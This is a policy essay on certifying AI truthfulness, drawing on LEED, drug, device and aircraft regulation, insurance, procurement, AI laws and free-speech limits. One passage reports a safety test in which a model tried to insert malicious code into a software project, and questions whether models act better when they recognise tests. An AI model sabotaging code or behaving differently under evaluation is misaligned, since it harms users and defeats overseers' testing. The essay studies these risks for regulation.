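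Simcoe and Toffel favour the explanation that the rules spread LEED by breaking a deadlock. Developers didn't want to attempt a LEED building without trained architects and contractors, who didn't want to pay for training without projects. A city that committed to LEED gave the professionals a reason to train, and private developers could then hire them. A further analysis found influence in both directions, with each private registration leading to about three more accredited professionals in the same city. Two other explanations fit the evidence less well. The effect was no larger in greener cities, as it should have been if the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, or in small markets, as it should have been if they had worked by making established suppliers cheaper.

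AI certification seems to be in a similar deadlock. Hadfield and colleagues found that certifiers wouldn't build tests without signs of demand, and developers can't buy certificates until someone offers them. A government that required an outside truthfulness test would pay for the first question sets and train the first evaluators, whom hospitals and banks could then hire. The current federal rules probably won't have this effect. They rely on documents that vendors write themselves, so they create very little work for independent testers.

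Even with a required test, the effect might be smaller than for buildings. Government is an unusually large customer for construction, while an AI company may have hundreds of millions of private users. LEED buildings also commanded higher rents, which gave private developers their own reason to want the certificate. On the other hand, software is less tied to one city than an architect's work, and a test of a widely used model would be useful to buyers anywhere.

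The study measured the spread of a certificate, not its environmental benefits. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that a government can lock a market into an inferior standard. If the first federal truthfulness test consisted of trivia questions, developers might spend years optimising their systems for trivia.

### Hospitals, insurers and app stores

Private organisations can also impose conditions if enough developers depend on them to reach customers. In health care, the Joint Commission accredits most American hospitals, and an accredited hospital can generally receive Medicare payments without a separate government inspection. If the commission required hospitals to use only AI systems that had passed a truthfulness test, developers of AI medical assistants would have few hospitals to sell to unless their products passed.

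The commission's work on AI is voluntary so far. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance for hospitals on matters such as governance, privacy, staff training and monitoring AI tools after installation, with a certification programme to follow. URAC, another health-care accreditor, also has an AI programme. Both programmes certify how an organisation uses AI, not whether the AI's answers are accurate. A hospital could govern its use of AI well and still buy an assistant that gets 10% of drug doses wrong, though good monitoring should eventually catch the problem.

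Certifying the hospital does account for how well staff catch errors, which a test of the model can't. Suppose one assistant makes errors in 5% of its summaries and busy staff catch 80% of them, so errors reach patients in 1% of cases. At another hospital, a worse assistant makes errors in 15% of summaries, but careful staff catch 95% of them and errors reach patients in only 0.75% of cases. A hospital needs to know both the assistant's error rate and its staff's catch rate. It can measure the catch rate itself, but most hospitals are too small to test every assistant on the market, so a falsehood rate measured by an outsider would usefully complement accreditation of the hospital.

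Insurers have an advantage over buyers because they don't need a pass mark. Suppose Tally gives a million answers a year, one in 10,000 of its false answers leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. If 5% of its answers were false, an insurer would expect five claims costing $100,000 in total. At 2%, it would expect to pay $40,000. The insurer can offer Tally's developer part of the $60,000 difference, and the developer gains from every further improvement.

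A few insurance products already work roughly like this. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than it did at first. It might pay out, for instance, if a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. An American start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents has a standard called AIUC-1, which includes outside testing for hallucinations. AIUC-1 is one of the existing standards most similar to a truthfulness certificate, though it also covers security, privacy and much else.

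Other insurers have started avoiding the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI losses has no reason to care about Tally's falsehood rate. Insurers have little claims history, and a mistake in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also price only the harms that lead to claims, and a tenant who gives up a valid appeal because of Tally usually costs the insurer nothing.

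App stores come closest to licensing, since Apple and Google can keep an app off most of the world's phones. Apple's guidelines already require medical apps that make accuracy claims about health measurements to disclose their data and methods, and Apple will reject an app if it can't validate that data and those methods. Google requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output, but this requirement doesn't involve checking facts.

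Requiring a certificate from apps that give legal or medical advice would be technically easy for either store. But Tally's developer could still offer Tally through a web browser, and could replace the model on its servers after the review without changing the app. Google would also have a conflict of interest, because it would be setting a condition for rivals of its own assistant. An outside certifier would reduce that conflict, as long as Google's assistant had to take the same test.

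### Small suppliers, resellers and paperwork

The cost of a test depends little on the size of the contract. If marking an answer costs $5, Tally's 2,000 answers cost $10,000 to mark. That is 0.2% of a $5 million contract and 20% of a $50,000 one. If each supplier had to pay, the smaller ones would drop out first, and the government would have fewer vendors to choose from. The buyer can avoid much of this by paying for one test and sharing the result with every agency. An agency that has added its own instructions or data would also run a shorter local test.

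Requiring documents creates a different problem, because many sellers don't have them. Baker Botts, a law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under GSA's March draft, that company would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance, although it had only clicked to accept the provider's standard terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) makes the same complaint about the June draft on behalf of contractors. Most contractors build products on other companies' models or just use those models, and can't force a developer to disclose anything. OMB acknowledged the difficulty in its memo and told agencies to take it into account.

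The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted a safe harbour for contractors whose AI provider refuses to cooperate. This would be fair to the contractor, but a developer with something to hide could then sell through resellers, refuse their requests and leave nobody responsible. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens, which seems a better way to help contractors.

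A falsehood-rate requirement would be easier on resellers than the present rules. Resellers can't find out how a developer trained its model, but they or the agency can ask the finished product 2,000 questions without anyone's permission. A reseller might fail the test because of a model it can't modify, but it could then switch to a better one, which is the response a buyer should want.

GSA's final clause extends duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued during the consultation that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle makes sense for privacy but works poorly for truthfulness, because a model's developer strongly influences how often the model is wrong, even if the developer never receives government data.

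Box-ticking is probably the most likely way for the federal policy to fail. Large developers already publish usage policies, model cards and user guides, so most can meet the minimum level by sending links. A contracting officer may lack the time or expertise to notice that a model card reports accuracy on school science questions when the agency needs answers about pensions. ENERGY STAR officials once accepted an email from a fake company as proof of an outside test of an air cleaner, a much simpler product than a language model.

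The buyer's interests also differ from users' needs. If Tally wrongly tells tenants that they can't appeal, the housing office that bought it may have fewer appeals to process. The office has no strong reason to look for that error, and the tenants have no contract to enforce. A purchasing condition is safer when someone outside the office chooses the test questions and publishes the results, so that tenants' groups and journalists can see what the office is paying for.

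## Requiring certification before deployment

A purchasing condition protects only the people served by a buyer that imposes one. A law that requires approval before deployment protects everyone within its scope, including tenants whose housing office would rather not look for errors, but it also delays good systems. Approval is worth the wait when users can't spot the errors, nobody would correct them soon after release, and each approved version stays in use for a long time. Medicines and aircraft mostly meet these conditions, but general AI assistants mostly don't, because developers replace them so often. As of December 2026, China's filing rules come closest to making a developer pass a truthfulness test before release, though they mainly cover other things.

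### Why check before release

Complaints, lawsuits and bad reviews depend on someone noticing an error, so they work poorly when Tally gives a tenant the wrong appeal deadline and the tenant doesn't realize it.

The number of users makes the problem worse. A housing adviser who misremembers the deadline may mislead a few dozen clients before a colleague notices, but Tally can give the same wrong date to everyone who asks. If 3,000 tenants ask each month and the developer takes four months to correct the error, 12,000 people get the wrong answer. Catching the error once, in a test before release, would let the developer correct it before any tenant sees it.

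Requiring approval before release also removes the advantage of skipping the test, but a minimum standard that a regulator enforces after release would do that too. The argument for requiring approval first therefore depends on how much harm people suffer between a system's release and its correction, and on whether anyone can compensate them.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains when rules that apply before harm occurs work better than lawsuits. Lawsuits deter companies poorly if victims can't tell who harmed them, or if the company couldn't afford to pay. Advance rules work poorly if the company understands the risks much better than the regulator does. False statements by AI systems present problems for both approaches, because most victims never sue and developers know far more about their systems than any government does.

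### Delay, entry barriers and unfamiliar designs

Delaying a better assistant also harms people, but they are hard to identify. A tenant who gets bad advice in March can't easily blame a regulator for holding back a better assistant until June. Regulators therefore tend to face more criticism for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful.

As with a purchasing condition, the cost of testing is hardest on small developers. If approval costs $500,000 per version, a developer with 10 million users pays 5 cents per user, while a start-up with 10,000 users pays $50. A start-up that can't afford approval can't sell its assistant to anyone, even if that assistant is more truthful than the larger developer's.

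Regulators may also struggle to interpret test results for a new design. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a disagreement over a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. When the institute and Anthropic replayed the episode, Anthropic found that its newer models started the attack in 0% to 13% of attempts, compared with 83% for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that the newer models behaved better only because they recognised the test, but the institute thought this was unclear.

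A truthfulness regulator could face the same uncertainty, since an assistant might check its facts more carefully when a question looks like a test. Using questions copied from real users would reduce the problem. Brinsa also argues that approval should cover a particular combination of model, permissions and safeguards, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This makes approval more accurate but requires many more approvals.

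### When a minimum standard helps

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) examines whether a minimum quality standard can improve a market in which buyers can't judge quality. In a simple version of the model, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best sellers have the most to gain elsewhere, so at any given price only those up to some quality *q* take part, and the average quality is *q* ÷ 2. A minimum standard *L* raises the average to (*L* + *q*) ÷ 2 but removes every seller below *L*. The standard helps if buyers gain more from the higher quality than they lose from the smaller supply.

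Akerlof's used-car example shows how a standard can help. Suppose that owners' valuations run evenly from zero to $1,500 and that buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. Without a standard, no car sells. If a standard bans the sale of any car worth less than $500 to its owner, all the remaining owners are willing to sell at a price of $1,500. Their average car is worth $1,000 to its owner and $1,500 to a buyer, so buyers accept the price and two-thirds of all the cars sell. The ban prevents no sales in this case because the worst cars weren't selling anyway.

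A stricter standard does less good. If the minimum is $1,000, only the best third of the cars can be sold, and buyers will pay $1,875 for one. Each remaining seller gets $375 more than before. But the owners of the middle third can no longer sell, and the total gain from trade falls by more than a third.

The owners of the best cars would still vote for the stricter rule, which helps to explain Leland's other main result, that an industry that sets its own minimum standard is likely to set it too high. Sellers benefit when a standard keeps out competitors and raises prices, and they have no reason to consider what buyers lose.

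This differs from the worry in California that private certifiers would make their tests too easy, because the incentives depend on who controls entry to the market. Certifiers that compete for customers are tempted to pass everyone, while a single industry body that can keep rivals off the market is tempted to pass too few. If a government let the largest AI companies write a compulsory truthfulness standard, they might make it too hard for their rivals to pass.

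A summary of Leland's model on the blog Healthcare Economist lists three conditions that make licensing more useful: buyers care a lot about differences in quality, they keep buying when the price rises, and better quality costs sellers little. An assistant that tells nurses about drug doses probably meets the first two, since a wrong dose can kill and hospitals will pay for reliable information, while an assistant that suggests film trivia meets neither. The cost of extra truthfulness is harder to judge and probably varies by subject.

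Another assumption of the model is that informing buyers directly would be too expensive. According to the blog, Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing where possible. But an AI regulator that has measured Tally's falsehood rate for a licence can publish that rate for almost nothing. Licensing is easier to justify when people would ignore the rate, or when someone else chose the assistant for them.

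Other economists are more sceptical. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agrees that buyers' ignorance often lowers quality but shows that this alone doesn't justify a minimum standard. If better suppliers have lower costs, not higher ones, some of Leland's conclusions no longer hold, including the claim that licensing always helps. Better suppliers could have lower costs in AI, since the most capable developers may also find it cheapest to build a truthful assistant.

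In a 2018 article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Stanford finance professor Jonathan Berk argues that prices fall when a market contains charlatans, so customers already get some compensation for the risk. He argues that forcing the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices. The argument is weaker for AI assistants because many people use them for free, including tenants who rely on the housing office's assistant, and a lower price can't compensate them for errors.

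### Drug approval

In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. They could start selling it if the agency didn't object in time. In 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to clear thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe, and kept asking for better evidence. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects and harmed thousands of babies abroad but very few in the United States.

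Since 1962, a company has had to show that a new drug works, not only that it is safe, and get FDA approval before selling it. Human trials usually take several years. FDA then aims to review a standard application in ten months and a priority one in six.

Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 a year after it. Peltzman concluded that patients lost more from having fewer new drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The law probably wasn't the only cause, because the number of new drugs also fell in Britain. But Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) compared the two countries and found that research productivity fell further in the United States, which suggests that the stricter American rules contributed to the decline.

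Faster reviews also carry a risk. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the number of withdrawn drugs was small.

Even careful reviews miss safety problems. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third were found after approval to have a significant safety problem. The FDA or the manufacturer withdrew only three of those, and most of the others got a new warning. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks.

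A truthfulness regulator could test an assistant faster than the FDA can test a drug, because it could ask thousands of questions in an afternoon, while a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse. Its serious disadvantage would be that assistants can change quickly. A drug is the same chemical 20 years after approval, so a one-year review can be worthwhile, but Tally may be a different system next month.

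### Medical devices that resemble older ones

The FDA has a quicker route for most medical devices of moderate risk. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, often without a clinical trial. This avoids much repeated testing when a company makes a small change to a familiar product.

The weakness is that small differences can add up. The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces, in 2005 without a clinical trial. By the time DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one, and an unusually large share needed another operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of comparisons behind the clearance through 95 earlier devices. Some were metal hips that surgeons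 had abandoned because they failed too often.

In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) route was not designed to establish whether a device is safe and effective. It recommended a replacement, which the FDA didn't adopt. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen (2011) found that 71% of the 113 most serious device recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved devices that had used this route. Most devices use it, so the figure doesn't show that devices that take this route are more dangerous than others.

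A regulator should compare every version of an AI system with a fixed limit, not only with the version before it. Because developers release new versions so often, a regulator might be tempted to use an equivalence rule, approving any update to Tally whose falsehood rate isn't clearly worse than the previous version's. But with 1,000 questions for each version, the regulator usually couldn't tell a 5% rate from a 6% rate. Five updates that each add one percentage point could therefore take Tally from 5% to 10% without failing a test.

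FDA has a better approach to frequent updates. A manufacturer of an AI device can submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works best for predictable changes, such as retraining on more recent scans. A truthfulness regulator could approve routine updates to Tally's database of benefit rules this way, but switching Tally to a new model would be harder to plan for.

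### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before an American manufacturer can deliver it to airlines. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX through this process in March 2017, as a modified version of an aircraft from the 1960s.

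The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing let the software act at lower speeds and move part of the tail about four times as far as first planned. Key FAA officials didn't know about the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

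*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a US House committee report, found that Boeing had withheld important information and that the FAA had supervised Boeing poorly. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix it, but let it keep flying. The agency grounded the aircraft only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

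The FAA became stricter afterwards. Boeing had planned to deliver a smaller version, the MAX 7, in 2019, but the FAA still hadn't certified it at the end of 2025, partly because of a problem with the engines' anti-icing system. It's hard to say how much of that delay made passengers safer.

Despite these failures, flying on a large American airline is very safe. No crash killed dozens of passengers between February 2009 and January 2025. Certification deserves some of the credit, along with pilot training, maintenance and independent investigations. Investigators study every major crash and publish the cause so that manufacturers and regulators can learn from it, whereas nobody investigates why a tenant missed an appeal.

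Tally's developer could fairly easily repeat the mistakes made with the MAX by running the approval tests itself, then changing Tally's instructions so that it answers questions it used to decline. To prevent this, a regulator would need to run at least some of the tests itself and penalize the developer for undisclosed changes, even ones it considered minor.

### Weighing a delay

Whether approval helps depends largely on how long people use the approved version. Suppose a hospital tool writes 1 million summaries of patients' records a year, and 100 of them contain a harmful falsehood. An approval process that reduces this to 20 prevents 80 harmful falsehoods for every year of use.

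The tool is useful even without approval. Doctors who write summaries by hand also make mistakes, and the tool prevents 200 more harmful errors a year than it causes. If approval takes six months, patients miss out on 100 prevented errors while they wait. The time needed to make up for this is

100 ÷ (100 − 20) = 1.25 years,

or 15 months after the approved tool goes into use.

| Time each version stays in use | Falsehoods that approval prevents | Prevented errors lost to the delay | Balance |
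|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40 | 100 | −60 |
| 1 year | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| 15 months | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 years | 160 | 100 | +60 |
| 5 years | 400 | 100 | +300 |

If every version lasts a year and approval takes six months, the process never prevents as many errors as it causes, and the difference grows by 20 errors with each new version.

This assumes that doctors go back to writing summaries by hand during each wait. If they can keep using the previous approved version, a delay only postpones the improvement. If the new version would prevent 40 more errors a year than the old one, a six-month wait leads to 20 more errors, and after a year there are still 60 fewer errors with the approval requirement than without it. A regulator should therefore let hospitals keep the old version while it examines the new one, unless the old one is dangerous.

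A shorter review also helps. If approval took two weeks and still found the same problems, the delay would allow about eight errors that immediate deployment would have prevented, and the review would make up for those errors in roughly five weeks.

The example also assumes that nobody would fix the tool without the regulator. Suppose doctors' complaints would have led the developer to make the same improvements within six months of an early release. By the time the approved tool arrived, the early one would have been just as good, so requiring approval would have brought no benefit and led to 100 more errors. If doctors never noticed the falsehoods, the table would be right. If the unapproved tool did more harm than handwritten summaries, the delay itself would protect patients.

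The hardest assumption to meet may be that the regulator can find the problems. A rate of 100 in 1 million is one harmful falsehood in 10,000 summaries, so a regulator that checked 10,000 summaries at random would have about a 37% chance of finding none, even in the worse version. To achieve the 80% reduction, it would have to concentrate on difficult cases, such as patients with similar names or recent changes in medication.

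### Existing law in the EU, China and Illinois

The EU's AI Act requires accuracy only from "high-risk" systems, which include AI that sorts job applications, assesses borrowers or decides who qualifies for public benefits. Article 15 requires such a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to maintain it throughout its life. The Act doesn't set a numerical level, but the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured.

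For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system before putting it on the market. An outside body may have to approve some biometric systems, and many products, such as medical devices, already need outside approval under other laws. The requirement is therefore mostly a compulsory self-declaration, and a provider that makes a false one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

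Accuracy in the Act isn't quite the same as truthfulness, since a system that ranks job applicants can be inaccurate without stating any facts. An assistant like Tally would probably fall outside the high-risk rules if it only answered tenants' questions, even though its mistakes could lead them to lose their benefits. A version that decided who got the benefits would be covered. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

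China's rules apply to a much wider range of assistants. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the filing works much like a licence, because a service can't properly launch until officials have reviewed and accepted it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process. Research and internal business tools are exempt.

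The April 2023 draft would have required generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard no language model could have met. The final version calls for providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. The US General Services Administration retreated similarly on its contract clause in 2026.

A Chinese technical standard from 2024 does set numerical thresholds. The provider must test the system on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The system must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The 5% limit serves the same purpose as the 85% rule in the housing agency's contract. But the standard mainly covers political content, discrimination and other legal risks. It covers accuracy chiefly for specialised services such as medical information, and its test of accuracy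 relies partly on mainstream opinion, which raises free-speech objections.

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The law applies to "large frontier developers". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, these are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028.

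The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published plan for catastrophic risks, not whether the model's answers are true. The developer must publish the audit report but can remove passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that state officials have no explicit right to see the full version. That secrecy might be acceptable for details about biological weapons, but a truthfulness scheme wouldn't need such broad exceptions, because a falsehood rate reveals no trade secret.

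| Law | What the developer must show | Who checks | Does it need permission to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Appropriate accuracy for the task, along with many other things | Mostly the developer | Usually not, except for some biometric systems and regulated products |
| China's generative AI rules | Mainly acceptable content, with some attention to accuracy | The developer, followed by officials | In practice, yes, for most public assistants |
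| Illinois's safety law | Compliance with its own plan for catastrophic risks | An independent auditor, once a year | No, but it must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee |

The Illinois filing requirement is closest to what Friedman called registration. A developer that ignores it can't legally operate a frontier model in the state, but officials don't decide whether the model is good enough. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

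### The American argument over approving models

The federal government spent much of 2026 debating whether it should be able to stop a model's release. The debate is about hacking, weapons and loss of control, not truthfulness. A developer could satisfy all the proposals below with a model that often gave tenants the wrong deadline.

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a bill that would require developers to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Developers could challenge a decision in court, and the law would override state AI laws. The negotiators hadn't published a text. One Senate proposal calls for 45 days of access to a model before its release, nearly as long as the seven weeks in which Google released four models in the autumn.

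Members of Congress have since put forward more detailed plans. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the assessments.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.
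- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also use independent verification organisations, but without binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. MONITOR is the clearest example of licensing, and its structure could in principle include a truthfulness test. But that test would have to cover many more models than tests for catastrophic risk, which need to cover only a few very capable ones, because a small, cheap assistant can give false advice about benefits as easily as a large one.

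For now, the companies' main public commitments are voluntary. On 29 September, they signed an accord with President Trump and agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

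The government already has more control over releases than it would under a purely voluntary system. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials were deciding which organisations could use the newest models first. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The administration finalised a framework for testing models in August but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An October article by Adam Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title. A secret standard is a poor model for truthfulness certification, because developers can't prepare for it and users can't tell what a pass means.

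Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called in October for an AI approval process like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). In July, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body to vet the most advanced models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) compares this body to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. At a summit in Dublin in October, Hassabis called for certification that keeps up with the technology and is proportionate to the risks.

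An industry-backed body could probably hire experts more easily than a government agency could. But Leland's result is a reason for caution, because the companies with the most influence over such a body might also benefit from a standard that newcomers couldn't meet. Hassabis works for one of those companies, though he may still be right about the danger.

A government regulator would need far more staff than the United States now has for testing AI. The Commerce Department's testing centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries the same Associated Press story. If the centre also approved assistants for truthfulness, political staff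 would be uncomfortably close to decisions about which answers count as false.

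## Preventing control over what counts as true

Whoever writes the reference answers for a compulsory truthfulness test gains some control over what AI systems tell people. The danger is small for questions with settled answers, such as the deadline for a housing appeal, and large for questions such as whether rent control reduces homelessness. A government can limit this danger by testing only settled facts and letting systems decline to answer other questions. In the United States, courts would probably strike down a ban on uncertified general assistants, but they give governments much more freedom to use labels and purchasing conditions.

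### How a few questions could change the answers

Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness and use them for censorship or propaganda. A minister could do this by changing only a small part of the test. Suppose the law allows Tally at most 50 wrong answers out of 1,000, and 3% of its answers are actually false. The housing minister persuades the certifier to include 30 questions about the government's record, with flattering but false reference answers.

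| What Tally does with the 30 questions | Marked wrong on the other 970 | Marked wrong on the 30 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers truthfully | about 29 | 30 | Fails with about 59 |
| Repeats the official answers | about 29 | 0 | Passes |
| Declines to answer | about 29 | 0 | Passes, if the rules allow it to decline |

Only 3% of the questions are political, but Tally's developer loses the whole market if Tally answers them truthfully.

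Critics of the 2021 proposal added that a captured standard could be worse than none. People would learn to distrust assistants that said whatever attracted the most clicks, but an assistant that repeated the party line with an official certificate might keep their trust for much longer.

A certifier can also favour one side without using any false reference answers, through its choice of which statements to check, which experts to ask and how literally to read a sentence. If a politician says there were "no delays" and there were three, the statement is false on a strict reading and roughly true on a loose one. The critics accused fact-checkers of reading one president's sweeping claim strictly and another's loosely. Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators settle what a statement means before judging whether it is true, and weight each reading by how likely listeners are to understand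 it that way. This would reduce the evaluators' discretion but not remove it.

Honest mistakes can do similar damage if nobody revisits them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, social media platforms removed or flagged posts that contradicted health authorities, which were sometimes wrong. Evans and colleagues suggest reversing penalties, where feasible, for claims that turn out to be true.

Developers have the power to shape AI systems' answers even without a standard. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, point out that turning a raw language model into a useful assistant requires choices about its behaviour, and conclude that the government should stay out of those choices. That leaves a few companies in charge, but users who distrust one company can switch to another, an option they wouldn't have under a compulsory national standard.

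Evans and colleagues also expect a bad standard for AI to do less harm than a bad standard for people, because people could still say what their assistants couldn't. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2021. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a Pew survey cited in FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). A fact that assistants can't state may reach far fewer people, even if it is legal to print.

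### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest protection is to test only narrow factual subjects, such as appeal deadlines and drug interactions, because a minister would find such a test hard to misuse. But people often disagree about whether a question is controversial, so somebody still has to decide which ones to leave out. If the certifier dropped every question that anyone disputed, a loud enough group could get questions about evolution removed. Evans and colleagues treat a question as settled if nearly everyone who investigates it thoroughly reaches the same answer. This rule is better, but whoever picks the investigators also has some power.

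A second protection is to let assistants express doubt or decline to answer. Under the 2021 proposal, evaluators who couldn't settle how minimum wages affect employment would penalise a confident answer in either direction and accept a tentative one. An assistant could suggest that the Earth is flat if it added that almost every scientist disagrees. Users might tire of constant caveats, which would give developers a reason to avoid unnecessary ones. Caveats may not protect people from a very persuasive system.

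Declining to answer prevents propaganda better than it prevents censorship. In the example, Tally can pass without repeating the minister's claims, but tenants who ask about the government's record get no answer, which would satisfy a minister who mainly wants to hide bad news.

Competing certifiers can help, depending on how many of them a developer must satisfy. Suppose there are three, and somebody has a 30% chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. The chance of capturing at least one is

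1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%,

and the chance of capturing all three is 0.3³, or about 3%. If Tally needs a pass from every certifier, one captured certifier can keep it off the market. If a single pass is enough, a censor has to capture all three, but developers can then look for the easiest certifier. The calculation also assumes that the three are truly independent, which they wouldn't be if the same minister appointed them all.

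Having several standards of different strictness would reduce what anyone could gain by capturing one. Evans and colleagues imagine an "impartial" standard for systems that mostly avoid controversy, and a weaker one for systems that discuss it but add suitable caveats and avoid egregious untruths. A housing office could require the first, while a tenants' union could offer an opinionated assistant under the second. This arrangement works only if the stricter standard stays optional for everyone else.

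Defenders of truthfulness standards also reply that critics judge fact-checkers by their most famous mistakes. It would be fairer to judge them by all their verdicts, including the easy ones, and to compare them with the alternatives. Most questions people ask an assistant aren't politically controversial, and assistants still get many of them wrong. So a certifier could do a lot of good without assessing answers on the subjects that worry critics most.

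### Are an AI system's answers protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting free speech. It doesn't apply to private companies, so a private label or an app store's rule raises no First Amendment problem unless government officials are responsible for it. When the government imposes a rule, a court first has to decide whether an assistant's answers count as speech.

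ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that the First Amendment protects AI systems' answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression. A federal court in New York had reached a similar conclusion about search results in 2014. ICLE argues that AI developers make comparable choices when they select training data and set policies for their systems' answers. Users also have a right to receive information, which could protect the answers even if a court rejected a developer's claim that they are its speech.

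Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. ICLE cites Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, but she also asked there whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company hands the decision to an AI tool. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. A government drafting a truthfulness law should therefore assume that the First Amendment applies.

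If it does, falsehood alone doesn't remove the protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law used to prosecute a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Four justices applied strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to show that no milder rule would work. Two more applied a less demanding standard, and thought it less dangerous to punish falsehoods about easily verifiable facts than falsehoods about subjects such as history or religion. Their opinion gives some support to a narrow test of appeal deadlines, but not to a general test of truthfulness.

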